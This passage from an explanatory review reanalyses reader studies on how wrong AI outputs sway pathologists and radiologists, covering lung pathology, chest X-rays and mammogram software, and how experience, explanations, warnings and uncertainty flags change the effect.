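The 2026 lung experiment is much larger. Guo and colleagues had eight pathologists, four senior and four junior, each read 658 cases with and without a model called PulmoFoundation, in random order and with a four-week break. The cases posed four kinds of question:

- whether a tumour in a lung biopsy had started there or spread from elsewhere;
- whether tissue examined during an operation, known as a frozen section, was malignant;
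- which main type of lung cancer a removed tumour was;
- which organ a tumour that had spread to the lung came from.

Over the 5,264 pairs of readings, accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings, presumably from 15 cases, since eight pathologists read each case.

In 93 of the 120 readings with a wrong AI prediction, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched that prediction. In 26 it was right, and in one it was wrong in some other way. Guo and colleagues write that pathologists "adopted the erroneous label" in 77.5% of these readings, but in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist's unaided diagnosis had also been wrong. In the other 12, the pathologist changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

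| What the rate measures | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |
| A right diagnosis changed to match the wrong prediction | 12 of 120 | 10.0% |
| The same changes, as a share of all assisted readings | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |

The first rate overstates the harm nearly eightfold, and it is the only one that a study without unaided readings could have reported.

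Even so, 10% understates how often a wrong prediction overturns a right diagnosis, because in most of the 120 readings the pathologist had also been wrong alone. The pathologists had been right alone in the 12 readings where the AI changed their minds, and possibly in the 27 that didn't match the AI. They had therefore been right alone in at most 39 readings, and the wrong predictions overturned at least 31% of those diagnoses (12 of 39).

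The true figure is probably not much higher. The published accuracy rates imply about 20 more readings that were right both times than the 4,327 the researchers list as confirming a correct diagnosis. The extra readings may be ones in which a pathologist kept the right answer despite wrong advice, although this is a guess. If so, pathologists who had been right switched to the wrong answer about a third of the time, close to the rate at which Pesapane and colleagues' mammogram readers abandoned a correct first grade.

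Accuracy on these 120 readings can't have fallen by more than 11 percentage points compared with unaided reading, from 39 right diagnoses to 26. The fall may have been smaller or absent, because some of the 26 right diagnoses could have been wrong without the AI.

### Why so few right answers turned wrong

Wrong suggestions harmed only a small share of all readings, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the model's accuracy. A comparison with the other two experiments supports this explanation.

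| Experiment | Right answers turned wrong | Share of all assisted readings | Share of readings with a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cell percentage, Rosbach and colleagues | 38 | 6.8% of 560 | Probably at least 14% |
| Carcinoma of the larynx, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | About 5 | 1.6% of 312 | 10% of 48 |
| Lung diagnoses, Guo and colleagues | 12 | 0.2% of 5,264 | 10% of 120 |

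The share of all readings harmed by wrong AI output was about thirty times higher in the first experiment than in the last, mostly because the AI in the first was wrong much more often. The larynx figures cover only carcinomas, but there too the harm per wrong output was about the same as in the lung experiment.

The model's error rate of 2.3% depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. One was whether a lung tumour had started in the lung or spread there, and the model and four rival models had all scored perfectly on it in an earlier test. The reader experiment didn't include predicting from the main tumour whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. When the researchers used the model for that in routine practice, it was wrong for 103 of 386 patients. The experiment also took place at a single hospital that had supplied some of the model's training slides, so the model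 might be expected to do well there.

The difference between 77.5% and 10% also arises because the model was wrong on cases that are hard for people. Without the model, the pathologists got at most 39 of the 120 readings of these cases right, or about a third, compared with 83% over all cases. The wrong predictions could therefore turn few right answers into wrong ones, whereas the false all-clears that Bernstein and colleagues invented were for cancers that the radiologists nearly always found without help.

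This pattern may not hold for every system. Software that performs poorly after a change of scanner or staining could fail on slides that any pathologist would read correctly, which would leave far more correct readings for its suggestions to overturn. Rosbach and colleagues' AI was used on unfamiliar image collections, which may partly explain why it did so much more harm.

The design of the lung experiment could also have hidden some harm. Half of the pathologists read each case with the AI first. If one of them remembered the wrong prediction four weeks later, her unaided diagnosis would have been wrong too, and the reading would have counted among the 81 and not the 12. The researchers found no sign that the order of the sessions affected the AI's benefit, but that benefit came overwhelmingly from correct predictions. With only 15 wrongly predicted cases, this effect would have been very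 hard to detect. A fairer analysis would use only the first session and compare the pathologists who saw the wrong predictions with those who read the same 15 cases alone.

The figure of 12 may also be too high. Over the whole experiment, 32 diagnoses were right without the AI and wrong with it. At least 19 of the other 20 came with a correct AI prediction. Pathologists' ordinary inconsistency probably explains many of those changes, and presumably some of the 12 as well.

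### What shared mistakes can still cost

Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues (2024), in *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology*, mention a similar result in prostate biopsies, where in a small number of cases pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one after the AI gave a wrong result. They also ask how much of the agreement that AI produces among pathologists comes from the AI being right, and how much comes from pathologists all moving toward the same answer.

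In the lung experiment, agreement between the pathologists rose from 0.55 without the AI to 0.76 with it, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy also rose, so most of the extra agreement must have been on correct diagnoses. But the pathologists also mostly agreed with each other on the 15 cases that the model got wrong, so a colleague who had seen the same prediction would have been a poor check on the first pathologist's mistake.

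Guo and colleagues propose that when the model confidently predicts that a sample is malignant, the first pathologist could sign the report without a colleague's review. In their test on consecutive patients, this would have applied to 83% of the 271 frozen sections, or about 225, and the prediction was wrong for about two of those. If the first pathologist made the same mistake as the model, as usually happened in the reader experiment, no colleague would check the slide before the surgeon acted on the result.

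## Whether experience and skill protect readers

Studies so far disagree about whether experienced readers cope better with wrong AI outputs. The newest readers in Munich asked for the most unnecessary scans, and the least experienced mammogram readers were the least likely to overrule a wrong BI-RADS category. But in Lee and colleagues' study, expertise made no significant difference to how well radiologists did with AI, and in Gaube and colleagues' study, years of practice did not predict who accepted wrong advice. Part of the difficulty is that a radiologist with 20 years in the job may be no more accurate than one with five, and an accurate radiologist may still be poor at judging when she is right.

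A wrong AI output can lower a reader's accuracy only on cases she would have got right alone. Her loss is therefore roughly her unaided accuracy on the cases that the AI gets wrong, multiplied by the share of those right answers that she gives up. Experience should raise her unaided accuracy and may lower the share she gives up. In an invented example, a beginner who is right alone on 50% of these cases and gives up 60% of her right answers loses 30 percentage points. A specialist who is right alone on 90% and gives up a third of her right answers also loses 30 points. The wrong advice harms both equally, although the specialist looks much safer because she still gets 60% of the cases right and the beginner gets 20%.

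### Small groups of beginners and specialists

Three of the experiments already described sorted their readers into groups by experience:

| Experiment and result | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: right category despite a wrong suggestion | 19.8% (11 readers) | 24.8% (11 readers) | 45.5% (5 readers) |
| Pesapane and colleagues: followed a shifted category seen before grading | 41.7% (2 readers) | 36.7% (2 readers) | 30.0% (2 readers) |
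| Munich aneurysm scans: change in follow-ups recommended, in 30 readings of false alarms | +12 (3 readers) | +1 (3 readers) | −2 (3 readers) |

The groups fall in the expected order in all three experiments. Three groups that didn't really differ would fall in that order one time in six, so chance would rarely produce it in all three, though experiments with less tidy results may have attracted less notice. The three most experienced groups contain only ten people in total. Only the Munich row compares readers with their own unaided reading, so only that row shows specialists losing less accuracy.

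In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested larger groups, with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them. Each participant judged three examinations of the arm or hand, chosen at random from 21. They answered alone, then with a heatmap, then with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The AI was a working system that had done well in the laboratory but got only 12 of these 21 hospital examinations right.

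Correct AI advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points over unaided reading, and wrong advice lowered it by 4.8 points. Wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Correct advice raised the radiographers' accuracy by 14.7 points and the students' by 13.0, so the radiographers weren't simply ignoring the AI.

The groups differ less in the raw counts than in those percentages, which are averages over examinations. When the advice was wrong, the students went from 81 right answers out of 146 to 26 out of 53, a fall of about six percentage points, and the radiographers went from 66 out of 109 to 22 out of 39, a fall of about four. The totals shrink because participants gave an unaided answer for each image but only one final answer for the whole examination. By then they had seen every view, which could have raised their accuracy even without the AI. If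 so, the experiment overstates the gain from right advice and understates the loss from wrong advice. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones.

There is better evidence that the students were easier to sway. They reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers (P = .044).

### 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays

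The largest body of evidence comes from the experiments in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), whose data are now public under the name Collab-CXR. In these experiments, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of a list of findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. An AI model gave its own probabilities for 15 of these findings, and the researchers planted no errors in them. Accuracy here means agreement with the average judgement of five chest specialists at another hospital, not with a biopsy.

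Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of these radiologists. One group of 107 read 60 X-rays once each, half of them with AI. The other 33 read the same 60 X-rays with and without AI, in sessions two weeks apart. Both designs randomised the order of the conditions, which few of the other experiments did. Yu and colleagues measured a radiologist's error as the distance between her probability and the reference, and the effect of AI as how much it reduced that distance.

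The effect on individual readers ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a worsening of 1.3, while unaided error ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Yu and colleagues tried to predict who would benefit, using whether a radiologist had more than six years' experience (the median), specialised in chest imaging, or had used AI tools before. None of these factors predicted who would benefit, separately or together. The half of the radiologists with the larger predicted benefit in the combined model improved by 0.07 points, and the other half by 0.09.

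Yu and colleagues found a gap of 0.83 points when they split the radiologists by how much the AI had actually helped them, which is the gap an ideal predictor would have produced. The intervals around the estimates of 0.07 and 0.09 are wide enough to include a difference of about 0.4 points, so the gap for experience could still be about half as large as the gap for an ideal predictor.

The size of the AI's own error made much more difference:

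| Distance between the AI's probability and the reference | Change in radiologists' error with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points smaller |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points larger |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points larger |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points larger |
| Over 80 | 16.8 points larger |

These are changes from unaided reading, so the AI did harm in the lower rows. The last row rests on only 371 judgements, compared with 176,130 in the first, and its 95% interval runs from 9 to 24 points. All 371 must have been overestimates, because the figure is identical in a separate analysis that sorted the errors by direction.

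In that analysis, AI probabilities that were 20 to 40 points too high made radiologists 2.9 points worse, while probabilities that were too low by the same amount made them 2.7 points better. Perhaps the radiologists tended to overestimate the probability on their own, so a low AI figure moved their estimates in the right direction. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring how readers think from these results, because the AI's errors were tied to particular cases.

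### Why the small and large studies differ

Yu and colleagues found that experience doesn't predict the overall effect of AI assistance, but experienced readers could still lose less accuracy when the AI is wrong. The study measured the effect across all the AI's outputs, the great majority of which were close to the reference. If beginners gain more from right outputs and lose more from wrong ones, the two effects can cancel. The Munich residents followed this pattern, finding more aneurysms but also ordering more needless scans. Yu and colleagues could settle the question by comparing experienced and inexperienced radiologists on only the judgements where the AI was badly off.

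The studies also differ in the range of experience they cover. Dratsch and colleagues compared people five months into mammography with people who had done it for a decade. The Collab-CXR radiologists were already working professionals, so splitting them at six years of experience compared established readers with more established ones. If readers gain most of the protection in their first year or two, that comparison would miss it.

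When a study has only two or three readers at each experience level, individual habits can easily be mistaken for an effect of experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the software's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. If one of the two senior readers in a small experiment often rejected AI suggestions out of habit, seniority would seem to protect readers from wrong ones.

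That study also separates experience in radiology from experience with a tool. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully, and rates of agreement can't show which.

### Skill and regression to the mean

Skill is harder to study than years in the job because researchers have to estimate it from readings that depend partly on luck. Suppose a radiologist who normally reads 80% of X-rays correctly gets 88% right in the unaided session. If she then uses an AI that has no influence on her, she will probably score around 80%, and the AI will seem to have lowered her score by eight points. An equally skilled colleague who scored 72% unaided will seem to have gained eight points. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to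 be followed by more ordinary ones.

Measuring readers' skill and the effect of AI on the same X-rays can make weak readers seem to gain more from AI than they do. When Yu and colleagues measured both this way, each extra point of unaided error went with about a third of a point more benefit (P < .001). The relationship was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set of X-rays and the effect of AI on another.

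Regression to the mean makes skilled readers look more vulnerable than they are when the same unaided readings are used both to rank them and to measure their loss. If the researchers in the British trial of older mammography software ranked readers this way, it could account for part of the loss among the six strongest. Groups formed by years of practice are less affected, because their members aren't chosen for their scores. Even so, if three residents happened to do badly in their unaided session, that would be enough to exaggerate how much the software helped them.

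More skilled readers generally remain more accurate when using AI, so a patient is better off with the stronger reader, regardless of which reader the software harms more. Radiologists who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with AI, overall and for 12 of the 15 findings. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, also found that junior doctors using AI remained less accurate than senior ones, although only after adjusting for the type of scan.

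### Weighing the AI against one's own reading

The AI in the chest X-ray experiments was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it didn't improve the radiologists' average performance. The radiologists did move their probability estimates toward the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and wrongly treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came largely from the same image.

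An invented example shows how these mistakes combine. Suppose a patient has a one in five chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a hazy patch that multiplies the odds by eight, to 2 to 1, or 67%. The AI then reports pneumonia because of the same patch. If the report adds no new evidence, her estimate should stay at 67%. If it were separate evidence of equal strength, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If she treats the report as separate evidence but gives it half weight, she multiplies the odds by about 2.8 (the square root of eight) and reaches 85%, which is still too high if the report adds nothing new.

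In Agarwal and colleagues' mathematical model, readers whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still do better with it than without it. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Experience in reading X-rays would not obviously prevent this, because a reader would need to know what the AI had detected and whether she had already taken it into account.

Confidence does not protect readers either. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when they were uncertain and less accurate when they were confident. A radiologist who is sure and correct has almost nothing to gain from advice, so any move toward a different estimate makes her less accurate.

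### Knowing how often one is right

Calibration is how closely a reader's confidence matches her accuracy. If two radiologists are both right 90% of the time, but one is 91% sure of her answers on average and the other is 98% sure, the first is better calibrated. In principle, a well-calibrated reader should be better at judging when to defer to the AI and when to keep her own answer.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, tested whether skill protects readers, using all 227 Collab-CXR radiologists. He converted their probabilities into yes-or-no answers, which were right 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it. To limit regression to the mean, he calculated each radiologist's accuracy and calibration from their other X-rays, leaving out the one on which he was measuring AI's effect.

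| Predictors in the model | Lower unaided accuracy, extra gain from AI | Better calibration, extra gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.34 points (P = .052) | Not included |
| Calibration only | Not included | −0.01 points (P = .96) |
| Both together | 0.69 points (P = .005) | 0.49 points (P = .026) |

Each figure is for a difference of one standard deviation between radiologists. Calibration predicts gains only when the model also includes accuracy. More accurate radiologists tend to be better calibrated, and the published coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7. Because accuracy goes with smaller gains and calibration with larger ones, leaving either out of the model obscures the other's association with gains.

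An overconfident reader's calibration gap is her confidence minus her accuracy. Among overconfident radiologists of equal accuracy, the better calibrated are therefore the less confident. They may gain more from AI because they move more readily toward its suggestions, which are usually right. If so, they might also lose more when it is wrong. Martin, like Yu and colleagues, measured the effect over all AI outputs, so his results can't rule this out.

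The link with calibration is also fragile. Its direction stayed the same in all of Martin's checks, but it lost statistical significance when he used a different measure of calibration (P = .24), weighted every radiologist equally (P = .054), or included only 140 radiologists who approximate Yu and colleagues' sample (P = .25). He had not registered the analysis in advance.

Readers change their answers more often when they are less confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience made 2,230 readings and changed 216 of them after seeing the AI's output. They changed 27.0% of the grades they had given with a confidence of 2 out of 5, and 3.6% of those given with a confidence of 5. Of the 216 changes, 131 brought the grade closer to the experts' consensus and 80 took it further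 away. Low confidence therefore made both good and bad changes more likely, and the study included no deliberately wrong AI outputs that would have separated the two.

The share of readings that residents made with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3% with the AI, while their exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents could see their earlier grades during the second reading, and nobody did a second reading without AI, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same mammograms again.

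## How order, display, explanations and warnings change the effect

Hospitals have little control over how well their radiologists judge their own accuracy, but they can choose when a suggestion appears, what it looks like, what explanation comes with it and what readers learn about the software beforehand. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from the University of Warwick, where the psychologist Melina Kunar and her colleagues test students with no medical training. After a short session learning to spot a few example cancers on mammograms, the students can read 1,000 images in about two hours, which would be a lot to ask of radiologists. Large differences between conditions probably reflect how people in general respond to software, but the error rates don't show how often radiologists would go wrong.

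### Searching before the marks appear

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether it helps to search an image before seeing the software's marks. Twenty students read 1,000 mammograms with the marks showing from the start, and 1,000 in which they searched, answered, saw the marks and answered again. In each set, 100 mammograms contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted onto a healthy image. The marks were red boxes placed to imitate imperfect software. Sixty cancers had a box around them, 20 had a box elsewhere on the breast and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box.

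The students missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes were there from the start and 21% when they searched first, and they made about as many false alarms either way. But searching first made them miss more of the correctly boxed cancers, 11% compared with 6%.

If the overall rates are plain averages over the three kinds of cancer, the students missed about 41% of the cancers with wrong output when the boxes came with the image, and about 26% when they searched first. Searching first therefore raised the miss rate by five points where the software was right and lowered it by about 15 points where it was wrong. It reduced misses overall in this set because 40% of the cancers had wrong output. If the software had boxed 90% of the cancers correctly, the same changes in miss rate would have raised the number of missed cancers from nine or ten in every 100 to 12 or 13.

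Nearly all the benefit of searching first came from images where the box marked healthy tissue instead of the cancer. When a cancer had no box, searching first made no significant difference (P = .14), and unmarked cancers were the ones the Nottingham radiologists missed. The students only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was. A student who overlooked the cancer, then saw a box on healthy tissue and changed her answer to "present" would have been counted as correct. In a clinic, she would have recalled a woman who had cancer, but on the basis of healthy tissue. Kunar thinks the students often trusted the box over their own search. They spent an average of 1.3 seconds on their first answer and half a second on their second, which is hardly enough time to search again.

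Some researchers suspect that readers search less carefully when they know the software will check the image afterwards. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers covered less of the image on their first look when marks would follow. She argues against this concern because her students missed fewer cancers overall. However, a careless first search would do most harm on the unboxed cancers, and the students' results on those are too uncertain to settle the question.

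The best evidence from radiologists, Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, is less encouraging. Shifted BI-RADS categories swayed radiologists about as often when they graded first as when they saw the suggested category first, so grading first may not have protected them at all. A reader who has already found a cancer has a reason to ignore a box elsewhere, but putting a lump in category 3 gives a reader much less reason to be sure that category 4 is wrong.

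Software can also hide its suggestions until the reader asks for them. Kunar tried this with another group of 20 students, who asked to see the boxes on only 34% of the images.

| | Boxes from the start | Boxes on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% |

Letting the students choose whether to see the suggestions mostly reduced the software's influence, both good and bad. The data are poor because Kunar had to discard 14% of the answers, many of them given within a fifth of a second. The radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment also had to press a button to see the suggestion, and they did so in 84% of tasks, so radiologists may be more interested in the suggestions than the students were.

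### A verdict in words

A red box attracts the eye and covers part of the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced it with a few words beside the mammogram to see whether the errors would go away. Their 152 participants were again untrained students, each of whom read 300 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The message was wrong for a third of the cancers and a third of the healthy images. The students fell into four groups:

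| Group | Message if the software suspected cancer | Message if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

The words misled students in much the same way as the boxes had. Overall, students missed more cancers when the software hadn't flagged one and raised more false alarms when it had wrongly flagged one. So eye-catching marks can't be the only reason people follow software.

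Students missed more cancers overall when every image carried a message (P = .007). Those groups also had the larger gap between cancers the software had flagged and those it hadn't. An explicit "Cancer Absent" seems to do more harm than no message, perhaps because a student who sees no message still feels responsible for the search. The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment received similarly explicit reassurance, and they missed far more cancers under the label "Normal" than when reading alone. The experiment didn't test the same X-rays with the corner of the screen left blank, so how much the word itself added is unknown.

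Patterson and Kunar recommend testing the first group's version in clinics because those students missed the fewest cancers, but the evidence for this is weak. Each version had its own group of students, and the second group missed more of the cancers labelled "Cancer Likely" than of those with no message, which the researchers can't explain. If chance or a quirk of the group caused that result, the same could be true of the first group's good result. None of the students read without software, so the experiment doesn't show whether any version made them do worse than they would have alone.

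Software also affects how cautious readers are. The software that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women, and when the Swedish readers used it, their sensitivity and specificity both moved toward those figures. The researchers distinguish this shift, which makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common, from an increase in every kind of mistake. They suggest that screening programmes could use the shift by choosing settings that lead readers to find more cancers in high-risk women and recall fewer low-risk women. If they are right, the choice of cut-off affects the radiologist's decisions as well as the software's. All the readers saw the same combination of scores and marks, always in the second session, so the study can't show which part of the display caused the shift.

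Readers were much more likely to drop flags they had been less sure of. The Swedish readers graded their suspicion on a five-point scale. With the software, they dropped 161 of the 416 flags they had graded 3 when reading alone, but only 7 of the 156 they had graded 4 or 5.

In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the software led readers to wrongly drop about the same share of flags for subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, as for obvious ones, such as calcifications (specks of calcium). They wrongly dropped 10 of 202 flags for distortion (5.0%) and 12 of 215 for calcifications (5.6%). Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also write that the software's errors more often led readers to dismiss subtle signs, but their counts don't support this. Readers did drop more flags for distortion overall, 46 compared with 17 for calcifications, but 36 of those 46 were on healthy women. Most of the dropped calcification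 flags, 12 of 17, were dropped wrongly.

### A mild warning and a strong one

In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), Kunar and Watson tested whether a warning before the session makes people less likely to follow wrong marks. Each of their three experiments had 40 untrained students, and the red boxes were right for 60% of the cancers, as before. The mild warning was that the boxes were likely to make students miss a cancer if they used them incorrectly. The strong one was that people rely on the boxes without searching properly, that the boxes are often wrong, and "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". (CAD is the older term for this kind of software.)

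| Warning | Images with something to find | Misses, box in the wrong place | Misses, no box | False alarms on boxed healthy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50%, half of them cancers and half harmless lumps | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Strong | 50%, all cancers | Fewer (P = .04) | No significant change | Fewer (P = .03) |
| Strong | 10%, all cancers | No significant change | No significant change | Fewer (P = .005) |

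Students who received the strong warning missed about as many correctly boxed cancers as the others. They also kept following wrong boxes to some extent, even though they had been told to ignore every box. Kunar and Watson think that people can't help looking at a bright box, which would explain why the warned students still benefited from the correct ones.

The warning reduced only false alarms in the experiment where just a tenth of the images contained a cancer, the closest of the three to real screening. None of the warnings mentioned unboxed cancers or helped people find them. Learning to distrust the AI's boxes may not make someone more likely to doubt an image without any.

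It is also unclear whether the warning caused the difference between the groups. The other 20 students in each experiment didn't receive neutral instructions. In the second and third experiments, they were told that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and were asked to use them. This encouragement could explain some or all of the difference. If it explains most of it, hospitals would gain more from promoting the AI less strongly than from adding a warning.

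Telling radiologists to ignore software their hospital has bought would be unrealistic. The warning was also more justified in the laboratory than it would be in many clinics, because 245 of the 305 boxes in the third experiment were on healthy tissue. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, which is closer to the mild warning, and it made no significant difference either. Neither kind of warning helps readers identify which outputs to doubt. Kunar and Watson propose training readers on the particular situations in which a product goes wrong.

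Students in the experiment with the mild warning also had to say whether each lump they found was cancerous or harmless. They more often called a cancer harmless when the box was in the wrong place. They had already found these cancers, so a misplaced box can make readers worse at classifying lumps as well as at finding them.

### When an explanation exposes an error

A warning applies to all of the software's outputs, while an explanation comes with a single output and could in principle show that this output is wrong. To do that, it has to include something the reader can check, and the check has to fail when the output is wrong.

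In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those whose AI explained its results reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those whose AI gave no explanation. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from healthy patients, with specificity rising from about 68% to about 77%. This fits the idea that explanations help when the AI reports a supposed lesion, which a radiologist can inspect and dismiss, but not when it misses one, because she then has nothing to inspect.

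Pesapane and colleagues found about half as many errors when heatmaps were shown, which fits the same idea because some of the maps may have contradicted the shifted categories.

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, gave radiologists and other doctors right and wrong advice on chest X-rays with one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation marked the part of the X-ray that the advice relied on, and a global one showed similar images from earlier patients. Doctors were more accurate with local explanations than with global ones when the advice was right, but they did about equally badly with both when it was wrong. They also accepted or rejected the advice faster with local explanations, perhaps because a marked area is easier to check than a set of similar images.

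Readers may trust an explanation for reasons other than how well it helps them check the AI. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with doctors who used three kinds of explanation while working out how far a cancer had spread. One kind let them check individual lesions and notice when the AI had got one wrong, but told them little about how the AI had reached the overall stage. They most trusted another kind, which resembled their own clinical reasoning, although reasoning that looks familiar can still lead to the wrong stage.

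### Explanations written by a language model

Large language models can write out reasons for any diagnosis, including a wrong one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of output from one such model, GPT-4, on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist typed in a diagnosis for each of 20 cases from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others saw either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a reason for each, or a step-by-step account of how the model had reached its diagnosis. The researchers left the model's mistakes in.

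| Format | GPT-4's main diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points (P = .15) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points (P = .45) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points (P = .001) | 30.4% |

(Where there are two figures in the last column, the lower one is for cases in which the explanation was right although the diagnosis was wrong.)

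The last column doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's errors. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about as often when they could read the reasoning (30.4%) as when they saw little or none (up to 30.6%). The advantage of the step-by-step format must have come mostly from cases where the model was right, perhaps partly because radiologists were more willing to accept a correct diagnosis once they saw reasons for it.

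The model also got one more of the 20 cases right with this format than with the diagnosis alone, which could account for up to five of the 7.2 points between those two groups. The step-by-step group was still ahead after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that the model got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but this also removed many of the cases where the advice could have mattered.

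The list gave the worst results. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top, so a radiologist who tested each possibility could have done better than the model's first choice. But when the first item was wrong, radiologists who saw the list mostly gave it anyway. A list with a reason for each entry resembles how doctors learn to weigh alternatives carefully, and perhaps the radiologists felt that this had already been done.

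Another possible explanation is that the model was wrong on seven cases with the list but on only four or five with the other formats, and radiologists may have made the same mistakes on some of the extra cases without the model. Spitzer and colleagues count radiologists as following the model whenever they give the same wrong diagnosis, which can greatly overstate the harm, as it did in the lung pathology experiment. Comparing these results with the unaided group's answers to the same cases would show how much of the 63% to 80% the model caused.

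### Flagging the uncertain cases

Software could also warn readers when not to rely on it. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammogram system that researchers presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 meeting. The system sorts the AI's results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain results, and advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment for the uncertain ones.

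One of the researchers, Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School, called for "larger reader studies", so they apparently did test it with readers, but Hall doesn't say how many took part. Average sensitivity was 61.7% unaided, 73.3% with the standard AI and 95% with the flags. (The summary at the top of the article gives 93%.) These percentages match 37, 44 and 57 cancers out of 60, so the result may rest on something like three radiologists reading 20 cancers each. A sample that small would also explain why sensitivity rose 33 points with no significant difference in the AUC, which would normally rise too.

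The flags also raised the negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who do not have cancer, from 66.4% to 94.6%. The set must have been heavily enriched with cancers, since about a third of the mammograms that unaided readers cleared showed cancer. In routine screening, well over 99% of cleared women are cancer-free, so flags could raise this value very little.

The results also don't show what happened on the cases that the AI got wrong. If most of its mistakes fall in the uncertain zone, the flags show the radiologist when to rely on her own judgment, which none of the warnings did. If the AI misses a cancer and marks the negative result as reliable, she sees a more persuasive version of "Cancer Absent". Such a system can therefore produce fewer misleading outputs but make each remaining one more persuasive. The net effect depends on how well the software's confidence matches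 its accuracy, and not all medical AI is well calibrated. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases, in which many gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence even though they could answer "I don't know". Those were chatbots, however, and software trained only on mammograms may be better calibrated.

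A correct uncertainty flag doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. The larynx software gave low confidence scores to all six carcinomas it missed, but the pathologists still often missed them, mostly where they had also missed them unaided. An uncertainty flag leaves the diagnosis to the reader, which may not help much on the hardest cases.

### The fear of having overruled the software

A radiologist may follow a suggestion she thinks is wrong because of what could happen if she rejects it and is mistaken. Das's *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials* summarises research, reported by Axios, in which members of the public judged simulated malpractice cases. Doctors who had rejected the AI's recommendation seemed more likely to lose.

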